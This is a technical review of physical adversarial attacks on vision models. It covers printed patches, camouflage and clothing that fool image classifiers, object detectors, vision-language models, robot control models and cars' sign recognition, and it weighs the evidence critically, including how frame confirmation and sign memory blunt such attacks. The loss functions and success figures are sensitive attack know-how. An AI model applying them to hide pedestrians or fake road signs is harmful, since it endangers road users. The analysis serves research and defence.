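The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication position by position. The mask $m$ sets how much of the blend appears at each pixel. If $m$ is 0.3, the blended value is 0.9 and the original value is 0.2, the result is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$.

The value of $S$ is never below 0.5, because the size of a gradient is never negative and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. Taken literally, the formula means that before the blending, even a part of the photograph that is irrelevant to its class loses half its strength, and a part with a gradient of 3 loses 95%. The mask can restore the original pixels afterwards.

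The attacker optimises $\alpha$ and $m$ together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( w_1 L(M_i(x'), y_t) - w_2 L(M_i(x'), y_c) \big) + w_3 \|m\|_1 + w_4 TV(m) - w_5 \, SSIM(x', x_c)$$

The first part pushes the classifier towards the target class $y_t$ and away from the correct class $y_c$. The rest keeps the mask small and smooth, and keeps the picture close to the original as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. A final transparency setting lets the attacker make the blend fainter.

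### The test with 100 prints

Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates and nine other classifiers as black-box victims. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each towards a random target class. They then chose 100 of these at random, printed them at 10 by 10 cm and photographed them with an iPhone 14 from 10 cm away. The table gives targeted success rates on six of the models for their attack and for a baseline that they call Copy/Paste Attack and credit to Casper and colleagues.

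| Victim | RFCoA, file | RFCoA, print | Baseline, file | Baseline, print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 100% | 87% | 88% | 37% |
| VGG-16 (surrogate) | 99% | 92% | 78% | 49% |
| VGG-19 | 96% | 67% | 62% | 37% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 65% | 60% | 27% | 20% |
| ResNet-101 | 59% | 38% | 12% | 7% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 43% | 39% | 14% | 8% |

Because the attacks are targeted, these success rates should be close to the attack gains. Printing and photographing also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76% to 60%.

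On ResNet-50, RFCoA kept 87% of its digital success after printing, compared with 42% for the baseline. Its advantage was small on the two black-box models where it lost most. It kept 70% on VGG-19, compared with 60% for the baseline, and 64% on ResNet-101, compared with 58%. The strongest evidence that RFCoA's patterns print well therefore comes from models that the attacker used to make them.

RFCoA holds up less well to changes in angle than its higher success rates suggest. The next table gives average success on the black-box models. TPA is a texture-based patch attack. The last column compares the result at 45° with the result at 10 cm. This comparison assumes that the camera faced the print in the 10 cm test and stayed at that distance for the angle test.

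| Attack | 10 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm | 45° | Share kept at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFCoA | 44% | 41% | 38% | 22% | 50% |
| Copy/Paste baseline | 14% | 13% | 9% | 8% | 57% |
| TPA | 10% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 50% |

RFCoA was the most successful attack at 45° because it was also the most successful from the front. It lost half its success at 45°, and the patches lost about the same share. It lost less than the patches between 10 and 20 cm, keeping 86% of its success compared with their 64% and 70%. This may be due more to size than to features, because RFCoA can spread its pattern over the whole print, so each part covers more pixels.

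The test distances are short even for such small prints. A 10 cm print photographed from 10 to 20 cm away appears as large as a 36-inch stop sign photographed from 0.9 to 1.8 m away. Wang and colleagues did not test the range at which a car would need to read the sign, and they did not vary the light.

The comparison with patches is also uneven in other ways. RFCoA computes a new blend for every photograph, while Casper's method makes universal patches, which is harder. RFCoA also replaces the entire picture, which suits an attacker who can show the camera a complete print but not one who can only put a sticker on an existing object. It is harder to judge whether the baseline had less area to work with, as patch attacks usually do. Its images had an average SSIM of 0.56, but a patch on 1/16 of the picture would leave most of it identical and the average at about 0.9. Wang and colleagues evidently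 ran the baseline with much larger changes than Casper's standard patch.

### Model errors and pictures of the target class

If people also see the target class in a print, the model has arguably described it correctly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this about their own patches, writing that a patch is "arguably not adversarial" to the extent that it resembles its target. The crane patch has some of a pufferfish's colouring and texture, and these may stand out more when the patch is small. Their disguise test can miss this resemblance because it shows the patch to the classifier at full size.

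However, they have good evidence that their patches do more than depict the target. When they pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class at the same size, ResNet-50's mean confidence in that class was only 0.0024. With crops from the middle of such photographs, it was 0.0018. An optimised patch that works must therefore contain something that these photographs lack.

RFCoA needs this control more, because it starts from pictures of the target class, strengthens the features that classifiers recognise in them and lays the result over another photograph. A fair control would blend in an unoptimised photograph of the target class with the same mask and transparency, but the comparison includes only other attacks. SSIM cannot replace this control, because the score can stay high even when a faint second picture is recognisable.

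Two further results fit either reading. RFCoA still succeeded on more than half the images, on average, after the surrogate models had undergone adversarial training. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the injected features are robust, but a model should also keep recognising a visible picture of the target. They also gave 100 of the altered images to MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures. The replies mentioned the target class or a synonym in 32% to 44% of cases, which is not necessarily a mistake if the target is visible in the image. Adding the target's name to the question raised this to between 50% and 65%, but the models may have been repeating the name, and there is no figure for unaltered photographs with the same wording.

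The distinction matters to whoever has to fix the system, because more robust training will not help with a picture that is ambiguous to everybody. An attacker may not care, as long as the system reacts. A tester can ask people to name what they see in the prints without telling them the target class first, since Casper and colleagues point out that it is much easier to find once one knows what to look for.

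### Patches from text prompts

Newer attacks follow the same principle as Casper's patches but replace BigGAN with a better generator, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys several that use a detector's loss to adjust the model's latents, one of them with EOT.

*Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues, 2023) presents the Natural Denoising Diffusion Attack (NDDA), which uses a text-to-image model instead of optimizing a loss. The attacker prompts the model for something like "a blue square stop sign" and prints the result, aiming for a picture that a detector identifies as a stop sign but a person does not. Sato and colleagues report that a Tesla Model 3 detected 73% of their printed attacks as stop signs.

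According to *MAGIC* (2024), which builds on NDDA, the method works by removing a sign's robust features (its shape, colour, text and pattern) and leaving non-robust ones that people do not notice. RFCoA assumes the opposite, that only robust features survive being captured by a camera. Both attacks work when printed, so the labels "robust" and "non-robust" are evidently a poor guide to which patterns a camera will preserve.

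Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*, provide evidence that much of these attacks' success comes from the pattern's resemblance to a real sign. In their digital tests, detectors generally reported a stop sign less often as the prompt removed more of its features. Removing only the colour lowered the average detection rate across five detectors from 60.35% to 44.91%.

Their main subject is the viewing angle, which NDDA ignores. Adding "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" to the prompts made the patches worse. They therefore taught the image generator a new word. They kept the generator fixed and adjusted only the numbers that represent this word, using the loss

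$$L = \lambda \cdot \max\big(y - \text{Det}(I_\theta), \, 0\big)$$

where $\text{Det}(I_\theta)$ is YOLOv5's confidence in a stop sign when the patch appears at angle $\theta$. With their settings of $y = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 10$, a confidence of 0.5 costs 3 and any confidence above 0.8 costs nothing, so the optimisation concentrates on the angles where the patch still fails. They simulated nine angles between −75° and 75° by warping the picture. This is EOT again, but the result is a word that an attacker can add to any suitable prompt.

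For the physical test, they printed the patches on office paper, set them up beside a road and photographed them from a fixed distance at 15 angles between −70° and 70°. The table gives the share of views in which a detector reported a stop sign, averaged over the angles.

| Patch | YOLOv5 (used for training) | YOLOv10 | RT-DETR | Average of five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel patch in the style of Brown | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
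| NDDA | 15.20% | 22.40% | 56.27% | 28.37% |
| NDDA with the new word | 60.80% | 42.20% | 69.87% | 51.75% |
| MAGIC | 17.33% | 9.60% | 42.67% | 22.72% |
| MAGIC with the new word | 72.53% | 55.73% | 89.60% | 65.86% |

This is better evidence about angle than either Casper's or Wang's, because it covers a wide range and the pairs of patches differ only in the added word. The improvement also carried over to detectors not used in training. The size of the gain is less certain. Ji and colleagues "carefully selected" 25 matched pairs for printing, without saying how. The word raised MAGIC's success by 24% in the digital tests and by 190% in print, and choosing favourable pairs could explain some of that difference. A single pixel patch is also a weak baseline.

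In another digital experiment, Ji and colleagues applied the same training directly to a patch's pixels instead of using the generator. The patch did well at the nine trained angles and on YOLOv5, but poorly at other angles and on other detectors. The generator had apparently kept the optimisation from fitting the trained angles too closely. Casper and colleagues had found that a generator strengthens a patch, and this result suggests that it can also widen the range of angles at which the patch works, at least for patches that still resemble the object the detector is supposed to report.

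The road test did not vary the light, the distance or the height of the camera. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of printed patch under five light intensities, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m and at angles up to 90° to either side. Without a defence, the patches could fool the detector under different conditions. But the trial had only 540 frames, or 18 for each kind of patch, and there were 15 combinations of light and distance even before counting angles. That is too few frames to show how light affects any one kind of patch.

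## When feature-level attacks hold up in physical tests

Digital tests have shown that a feature loss can help an attack transfer, but mostly with faint perturbations spread over a whole image. Two recent studies of patterns on objects found that their attacks were clearly weaker without the feature loss. However, both studies made this comparison in simulators, and neither measured how the feature loss affects the range of viewing angles or lighting conditions in which the pattern works.

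### Which attacks use a feature loss

Attacks on the hidden layers of object detectors go back at least to *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018). Its attack adjusts the perturbation on a stop sign to increase the difference between the detector's feature maps for the perturbed and clean signs at a few selected layers. The paper attributes a 7% increase in the attack's working distance and angle to this step. This is the most direct claim that a feature loss helps an attack work over a wider range of distances and angles, but the effect is small. If a sign fooled the detector from up to 20 m away, a 7% increase would add 1.4 m.

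*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) presents DAS, which uses camouflage to draw a model's attention away from the target object and towards its surroundings. Attention here means the parts of the image that most influence the model's output. These tend to be similar across models, so camouflage made against one model should also work against others. The camouflage also keeps the shapes of an ordinary picture, which makes it less suspicious to people. The paper reports better results than earlier attacks in digital and physical black-box tests, but leaves testing on a real vehicle to future work.

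Liu and colleagues call their vehicle camouflage JMOF. Its output loss lowers the confidence of every predicted box that overlaps the car by more than a set amount, whatever class the detector assigns to it. Its feature loss is

$$L_{fea} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\Big(1 + \mu_l^2 + \sqrt{\sigma_l^2 + \epsilon}\Big)$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the mean and variance of the feature values inside the car's outline at layer $l$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 3, the layer contributes $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. If both fall to 0.5, it contributes $\log 1.75 \approx 0.56$. The loss therefore makes the car's area in the feature maps weak and uniform, whereas a distance loss rewards any change from the clean features.

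Lu and colleagues train their robot patch without an output loss. Besides the two terms that push the patched features away from the clean ones, their loss has a third that draws the model's attention to the patch when the model processes the important words of an instruction. A fourth makes the patch's features resemble words such as "put" or "left" and differ from the actual instruction. Before each round of changes to the patch, the attacker adds faint noise to the camera image that partly cancels the patch's effect, so the patch has to become stronger.

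Two other recent attacks talk about features but have no feature loss. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, describe their printed clothing as suppressing the features by which a detector recognises people. But their loss contains only the detector's confidence in the person, a penalty for detections in a sequence of video frames, and total variation. In the video penalty, frame $t$ of $T$ has the weight

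$$w_t = \alpha^{T-t} \Big(1 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \prod_{j=i}^{t-1} \hat{S}_j \Big)$$

where $\hat{S}_j$ is close to 1 if the attack hid the person in frame $j$ and close to 0 if it failed, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With both set to 1, the fourth frame has a weight of 4 if the attack hid the person in all three earlier frames, but only 2 if it failed in the second. A detection that ends a long run of successes is therefore expensive.

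Huang and colleagues measured the detector's features only after making the pattern. The average size of the features was 3.207 for AdvSerial and 3.627 for AdvReal, an earlier clothing attack. Their comparison has no figure for ordinary clothing, so it doesn't show how much either pattern suppressed the features. In any case, an output-level attack also has to change the features at some point before the output.

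*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* says in its introduction that its attack, AdvAD, combines feature-level and output-level gradients, but the loss has no feature-level term. It multiplies the average object confidence by a classification loss and adds total variation. AdvAD is still a useful comparison because it optimises one patch on two detectors to help it transfer.

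| | JMOF | Robot patch | AdvSerial | AdvAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature loss | Yes, with an output loss | Yes, without an output loss | No | No |
| Surrogates | Four detectors | One robot model | One detector per pattern | Two detectors |
| Other victims | Convolutional and transformer detectors | Fine-tuned versions of the surrogate, and π0 | Other detectors | SSD |
| Angles and distances | Simulated: all round the car, 0–50° above it, 5–40 m | Patch shifted, skewed and rotated during optimisation | Simulated: 0–180° of pitch at 10 m. Real: about 9.5–45° of pitch, 5–30 m | Several viewpoints, no separate rates |
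| Light | Simulated: sunny or overcast, at noon or at dawn and dusk | No separate test | Simulated: five kinds of weather. Real: good and poor light | Several conditions, no separate rates |
| Physical test | Printed film on a 1:18 model car | A robot performing three tasks | Printed clothing | Printed patches, examples only |
| Result without the feature loss | Attack success falls by 13 to 19 points | Robot completes 85.75% of tasks, up from 61.50% | Nothing to remove | Nothing to remove |

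### Removing the feature loss

Liu and colleagues removed one part of JMOF at a time and tested each version in the driving simulator CARLA. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

| Version | Four surrogates | Other convolutional detectors | Other transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| No feature loss | 57.91% | 68.75% | 64.93% |
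| No output loss | 40.71% | 41.68% | 46.95% |
| No smoothness loss | 63.67% | 67.90% | 66.45% |
| No protection for hidden parts of the texture | 66.56% | 73.56% | 70.33% |
| No random removal of texture blocks | 69.97% | 75.85% | 73.42% |

The feature loss helped, but the attack's success rate was 17 to 27 percentage points lower with the feature loss alone than with the output loss alone. For the other convolutional detectors, the feature loss mattered about as much as the smoothness loss (total variation).

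Removing the feature loss lowered the attack's success by 18.9 points on the surrogates and by 13.3 and 15.1 points on the other detectors. Liu and colleagues conclude that the feature loss keeps the pattern from overfitting to the surrogates, but if that were its main effect, removing it should have hurt the attack most on the detectors that the attacker had not used. The feature loss seems instead to have improved the optimisation in general, possibly because it still provides a gradient when no predicted box overlaps the car enough to contribute to the output loss. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated optimisations, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

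The robot experiment is better evidence for transfer. Lu and colleagues optimised their patch on OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a robot arm, and tested it on OpenVLA-oft, a group of models derived from it by further training. They call this setting "physical" because OpenVLA-7B had learned from recordings of real robots, but the OpenVLA-oft models were tested in a simulator called LIBERO. The next table shows the share of tasks that the robot completed, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

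| Patch | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 97.00% |
| Best of six output-level patches | 84.50% |
| Full method | 61.50% |
| Without both feature terms | 85.75% |
| Without the term for feature similarity | 70.75% |
| Without the term for feature distance | 64.00% |
| Without the term for matching words | 63.50% |
| Without the attention term | 62.50% |
| Without the added noise | 62.25% |

Without the two feature terms, the patch did no better than the best output-level patch. Removing them also disables the step that adds noise, because that step uses the same loss. But removing only the noise raised the completion rate by just 0.75 points, so losing the noise can't account for a difference of 24 points.

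Each figure comes from 400 attempts. Even if these were independent, differences of less than about seven points could be due to chance. The results therefore support a benefit only from the feature terms, especially the one based on similarity, although Lu and colleagues say that every part of the method helps. The similarity term controls the direction in which the features move, while the distance term mainly controls how far. An attack that only pushes the features as far as possible from their clean values may therefore miss much of the benefit.

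On the surrogate, the best output-level patch was slightly stronger. The surrogate completed no tasks under that patch and 2.75% under the feature patch. The feature patch was stronger only on other models, as expected from a loss that improves transfer. The opposite happened with JMOF.

### Surrogates, pattern size and renderers

Attackers can also improve transfer by using several surrogates. AdvAD shows how much this helps without a feature loss. The table gives the mAP of three detectors on digital COCO images, so lower figures again mean stronger attacks.

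| Patch optimised on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square (no optimisation) | 58.89% | 46.95% | 56.89% |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09% | 33.87% (unseen) | 21.00% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15% (unseen) | 28.30% | 29.03% |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% (unseen) |
| All three | 22.91% | 29.40% | 30.65% |

Every patch optimised on two of the detectors also worked on the third, lowering its mAP by 13 to 31 points more than a grey square did. Unexpectedly, the patch optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD was weaker against YOLOv5 than the patch optimised on the two detectors other than YOLOv5. Chance differences between optimisations may partly explain this.

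AdvAD had a modest advantage over AdvPatch, which was optimised on a single surrogate, a small YOLOv5 model. AdvAD lowered the mAP of SSD to 32.08%, compared with 37.47% for AdvPatch. The two attacks also differ in their losses and random transformations, so the second surrogate may not account for the whole gap. Removing the rule that adjusts the surrogates' weights during optimisation changed the three results by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

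In the JMOF experiments, both the number and the choice of surrogates affected transfer. Liu and colleagues chose detectors whose gradients with respect to the texture differed. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Transfer improved as they went from two surrogates to four, but hardly improved with a fifth, whose gradients resembled those of models already in the set. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are very similar, made a much worse pair than two dissimilar models.

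Surrogate models can also require different changes to the texture, so their gradients conflict. JMOF divides the texture into blocks and adjusts the gradients within each block to remove the conflict. Using blocks of 16 by 16 pixels instead of the whole texture raised attack success by 13.9 points on the surrogates, 11.1 on the other convolutional detectors and 6.3 on the other transformers. For the convolutional detectors, this gain is nearly as large as the one from the feature loss. Comparing JMOF with an older attack that used one surrogate therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the feature loss.

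Some evidence also suggests that a feature attack can transfer better than an attack on a badly combined set of surrogates. Liu and colleagues tested TACO, which simply adds up the losses of several detectors, with very different detectors as surrogates. It transferred less well than HTCA, a feature attack optimised on YOLOv3 alone. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feature loss.

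Size can matter more than any of these choices. Lu and colleagues changed only the area of their robot patch:

| Share of the image | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 79.75% |
| 5% | 61.50% |
| 7% | 39.00% |
| 10% | 20.75% |

Doubling the area from 5% to 10% lowered the completion rate by 41 points, while the feature terms lowered it by 24. A small difference in size could therefore hide the effect of a feature loss or be mistaken for it.

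The renderer is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues moved several older attacks, including DAS, to their own renderer, which models direct and reflected light, and optimised them again with the same losses. The attacks became more successful, though they still did worse than JMOF. Some of JMOF's lead over the published versions of these attacks must therefore come from better rendering.

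### Angle and weather without a feature loss

AdvSerial shows that an output-level pattern can work over a wide range of angles. Huang and colleagues rendered people in the patterned clothing from 10 m away, moving the camera in an arc from in front of them (0°) to directly above (90°) to behind (180°). AdvSerial succeeded almost every time between 0° and 60°, and at least 95% of the time between 90° and 180°. But between 80° and 90° its success rate fell to about 57.3%, while those of two older attacks, AdvTexture and NatPatch, stayed above about 75%.

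Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the head and shoulders, which hide much of the torso pattern when the camera is almost overhead. AdvTexture spreads its pattern more evenly, so more of it stays visible on the shoulders. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because AdvSerial succeeded at least 95% of the time with the camera just past the vertical, where the view of the torso is equally poor.

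The wide range probably comes from the optimisation and the size of the pattern. Huang and colleagues covered about 85% of the body and rendered it in many poses and from many viewpoints. In their comparison, they kept the patterned area equal but did not re-optimise earlier researchers' released patterns for views from above. This explanation fits the AdvScene experiments, in which sampling more varied geometric changes made a patch work over a wider range of views.

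Their ablation also covers parts of the attack other than features. On YOLOv5, removing together the smooth joins between pieces of texture, the varied poses and the video penalty lowered success from 89.85% to 82.75%. They ran each configuration three times, with a standard deviation of at most 0.58 points, so the drop is probably real, though most of the attack's success remained.

Huang and colleagues also used PADetBench, a separate benchmark of simulated scenes. The camera looked down at 60° from 8 to 12 m away, in five kinds of weather. They tested five versions of the clothing, each optimised on a different detector.

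| Weather | Missed in ordinary clothing | Missed in AdvSerial clothing | Attack gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.56% | 29.17–45.83% | 24–40 |
| Clear night | 30.56% | 54.17–79.17% | 24–49 |
| Hard rain | 6.94% | 20.83–43.06% | 14–36 |
| Fog | 26.39% | 55.56–79.17% | 29–53 |
| Fog and rain | 13.89% | 56.94–79.17% | 43–65 |

The clothing seems to work far better on a clear night than on a sunny day largely because the detector misses more people at night even when they wear ordinary clothing. The lowest gain is the same in both conditions. Fog makes the attack stronger even after subtracting the errors the detector makes with ordinary clothing.

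The sunny-day results are also much lower than in the first simulation, where AdvSerial never fell below about 57%. The first test used the same kind of rendering as the optimisation, while PADetBench has its own scenes and people. The lighting also differed, so the gap has more than one possible cause. Still, near-perfect success in an attacker's own renderer does not reliably predict success elsewhere.

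JMOF, like the older attacks, was least effective on side views of the car, but its effectiveness dropped less there than theirs did. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop mainly to the random removal of texture blocks, which keeps the optimisation from concentrating the pattern's effect on the front and rear. They do not credit the feature loss, and they give no results by angle for the version without it.

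### Tests with real objects

To test JMOF physically, Liu and colleagues wrapped a 1:18 model car in printed film. The attack succeeded in 65.71% of trials on the surrogates, 72.76% on the other convolutional detectors and 70.63% on the other transformers. These rates are 9 to 11 points lower than in the simulator, a fairly small loss. Liu and colleagues varied the angle, distance and surroundings but did not report separate rates for them. At this scale, the simulated distances of 5 to 40 m correspond to only 0.28 to 2.2 m.

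Neither this test nor the real-robot test included a version without the feature loss. Lu and colleagues had the robot attempt three tasks, three times each, and it failed every time with the patch in view. If the nine attempts were independent, the true failure rate would probably be above 70%. The patch worked in several positions, but the trial didn't compare it with a random or output-level patch. The trial shows that the attack can work on a real robot, but without these comparisons it can't establish why the attack works.

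AdvSerial has the most detailed physical test of the four attacks. Huang and colleagues filmed people in printed clothing with a surveillance camera 3 m above the floor indoors and 5 m above the ground outdoors. In 392 of 525 pictures, or about 75%, YOLOv5's confidence in the person fell below 0.5. Posture had a strong effect:

| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running |
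|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvTexture | 8.42% | 21.67% | 61.34% | 53.28% | 48.93% |
| AdvReal | 14.36% | 23.41% | 52.18% | 57.35% | 41.76% |
| AdvSerial | 8.73% | 17.58% | 29.27% | 35.63% | 15.82% |

The figures are detection rates. AdvSerial was no better than AdvTexture on a person standing still but much better on a moving one, as expected from its varied poses and video penalty. The comparison may also favour AdvSerial because Huang and colleagues optimised its pattern on YOLOv5, while the older attacks' released patterns, used in the digital comparison, were optimised on YOLOv2. If the clothes carried the same patterns and YOLOv5 was the victim, only the older attacks had to transfer to a different detector.

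The physical test reached only about 45° of pitch, so it did not check the drop between 80° and 90°. When the camera circled the person at 3 m, the patterns for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 almost never worked from a few directions behind the person, although AdvSerial had succeeded at least 95% of the time from behind in the simulation.

### Similar and dissimilar victims

Attacks that use a feature loss have worked best when the victim model is closely related to the surrogate. Lu and colleagues tested this with two versions of their patch, one optimised on a surrogate trained in simulation and the other on a surrogate trained with real recordings. The table shows the share of simulated tasks that the robot completed.

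| Victim | Surrogate's training data | No patch | Best output-level patch | Feature patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft, trained on all tasks | Simulated | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-oft, trained on all tasks | Real | 98.25% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft, separate models | Simulated | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% |
| OpenVLA-oft, separate models | Real | 97.00% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
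| π0 | Simulated | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% |
| π0 | Real | 92.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

The feature patch was 17 to 36 points ahead on the models derived from OpenVLA. On π0, which has a different architecture and different training data, it led by 2.5 and 5.5 points, and the robot still completed more than 80% of its tasks. Each figure comes from 400 attempts, so the 2.5-point lead could easily be due to chance. These results show that the patch is much weaker against π0 than against the OpenVLA family, although Lu and colleagues describe it as universal.

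The car experiments show a similar limit. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DAS, optimised on YOLOv3, kept some of its effect on that detector and related ones but lost much of it on very different networks. JMOF also transferred poorly to ConvNeXt and RTMDet when it used only one surrogate, even with its feature loss and better renderer. An attacker who doesn't know the target model's architecture therefore needs varied surrogates as well as a feature loss.

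Output-level attacks also lose strength on dissimilar models. An AdvSerial pattern optimised on YOLOv5 succeeded in 87.05% of cases on YOLOv2, but patterns optimised on the YOLO models succeeded in only 3.81% to 29.90% on Faster R-CNN. Huang and colleagues report 79.24% elsewhere for a pattern reportedly optimised on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN. That figure seems incompatible with the lower range, so it is weak evidence of transfer. With AdvSerial, the newer YOLOv12 still detected 92.38% of the people, about the same as with AdvReal.

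Transfer becomes even harder when the attacked model performs a different task. Liu and colleagues tested their camouflage on segmentation models, which mark every pixel that belongs to the car. They measured how closely the marked area matched the car's actual area, with 100% for a perfect match.

| Camouflage optimised on | KNet | SAN | MaskFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.80% | 84.41% | 85.14% |
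| Two detectors | 71.39% | 80.44% | 54.66% |
| One detector and KNet | 37.91% | 63.20% | 27.05% |

The camouflage optimised on two detectors greatly disrupted MaskFormer but hardly affected SAN. Replacing one detector with a segmentation model made the attack much stronger on all three segmentation models, including the two not used to optimise it. Attacking features shared between detectors was evidently not enough for reliable transfer to segmentation.

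Liu and colleagues left the feature loss out of their attack on models that estimate distance from a single image. They argue that these models rely on the overall layout of a scene and recover well from local disturbances in their features, so a feature loss would only slow the optimisation. They don't report a comparison with and without it, but their decision is a useful warning against adding a feature loss to every attack.

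## What the tests say about deployed systems

Most experiments so far count errors in single images. A car or a surveillance system processes many images a second and combines the results before it acts, so an attack can fool the detector in most of them without changing what the system does.

### Three detections in ten frames

Many systems accept an object only after the detector has found it several times, so that one false detection doesn't trigger the brakes. Suppose a car confirms a pedestrian after at least 3 detections in 10 frames, and a patch hides the pedestrian in 70% of frames. The detector then finds the pedestrian with a probability of 0.3 in each frame. If the frames are independent, the probability of two or fewer detections is

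$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k} \, 0.3^k \, 0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.028 + 0.121 + 0.233 = 0.38$$

The attack therefore fails within the first ten frames 62% of the time. The probability that it survives three separate groups of ten frames is $0.38^3$, or about 5.5%.

| Frames in which the patch hides the pedestrian | Unconfirmed after 10 frames | After 30 frames | After 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
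| 50% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 68% | 31% | 2% |
| 90% | 93% | 80% | 48% |
| 95% | 99% | 97% | 89% |

These figures assume separate groups of ten. A system that checks every run of ten successive frames gives the detector even more chances.

The same rule helps an attacker who wants the car to detect something that isn't there. A false stop sign that fools the detector in only 30% of frames has a 62% chance of being confirmed within the first ten frames and a 94% chance within 30.

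Frames from the same approach are not independent, as the vase experiment showed. In the extreme case, a patch hides the pedestrian in every frame on 70% of approaches and in no frame on the rest. The average success rate per frame is still 70%, but the pedestrian stays unconfirmed on 70% of approaches instead of 6%. A tester should therefore keep the frames of each approach in order and apply the system's own confirmation rule to them.

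### More cameras and other sensors

A second camera helps if it fails at different times from the first. If a patch hides an object from each camera 70% of the time and the failures are independent, it will hide the object from both 49% of the time. Two cameras that run the same model from almost the same position will usually fail together, though even a small offset can matter, as it did for the two lenses of Biton and colleagues' camera.

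Lidar and radar measure distance with their own light or radio waves, so a flat printed pattern should hardly affect how they register a pedestrian or a parked car. They are much less help with road signs, whose meaning is in the print. The benefit also depends on how the system combines its sensors. If any one sensor can trigger the brakes, an attacker has to fool all of them to hide an obstacle, but only one to create a false obstacle.

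### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands, which they call C1 to C4. They reproduced three published sign-hiding attacks that had worked on unfamiliar detectors in physical tests, and optimised each on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN. They printed the patterns and drove each car past the signs three times per pattern, on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

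| Car and sign | Attack set-ups that worked | Car remembers the sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 set-ups worked on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. One success used Eykholt and colleagues' method, optimised on Faster R-CNN, and the other used the feature-map attack in *Seeing isn't Believing*, optimised on YOLOv5. Each method failed on the same car when optimised on the other surrogate, so the results don't favour either kind of objective.

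Wang and colleagues say they can't calculate statistical significance for a single set-up because its three results were identical. But an exact binomial calculation is possible, and it shows that three failures in three independent runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. Each failure alone is weak evidence, so the evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to commercial cars comes from all 28 failures together.

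To find out why the attacks failed, the researchers showed each parked car a normal sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present because they had stored its type and position until they passed it. Ordinary tracking typically retains an object for less than three seconds. A hiding attack can therefore fail if the car sees the sign clearly for one second, and an attack using a false sign needs to fool the detector for only that long.

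The researchers turned this into a formula. They divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in stretch $j$. The chances of hiding a sign and of creating a false one are then

$$P_{hide} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{appear} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, hiding succeeds on 3% of approaches and a false sign on 97%. They applied the formula to outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, this time with full access to the detector:

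| Attack | Average over all distances | Worst 5 m range | Estimated success per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The first attack succeeded in all frames from 25 to 30 m but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 m, where a car with a memory would detect the sign and remember it. The third attack's estimate is higher than its success rate at its worst range because the formula averages neighbouring ranges when a car crosses several of them before it can memorise a sign.

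Multiplying the rates assumes that an attack's success on one stretch is independent of its success on the others. If one print does well or badly along the whole approach, the attack's true success rate could be closer to its rate on the worst stretch, which is 10% for the first attack and 57% for the second, compared with 6.6% and 45% from multiplying.

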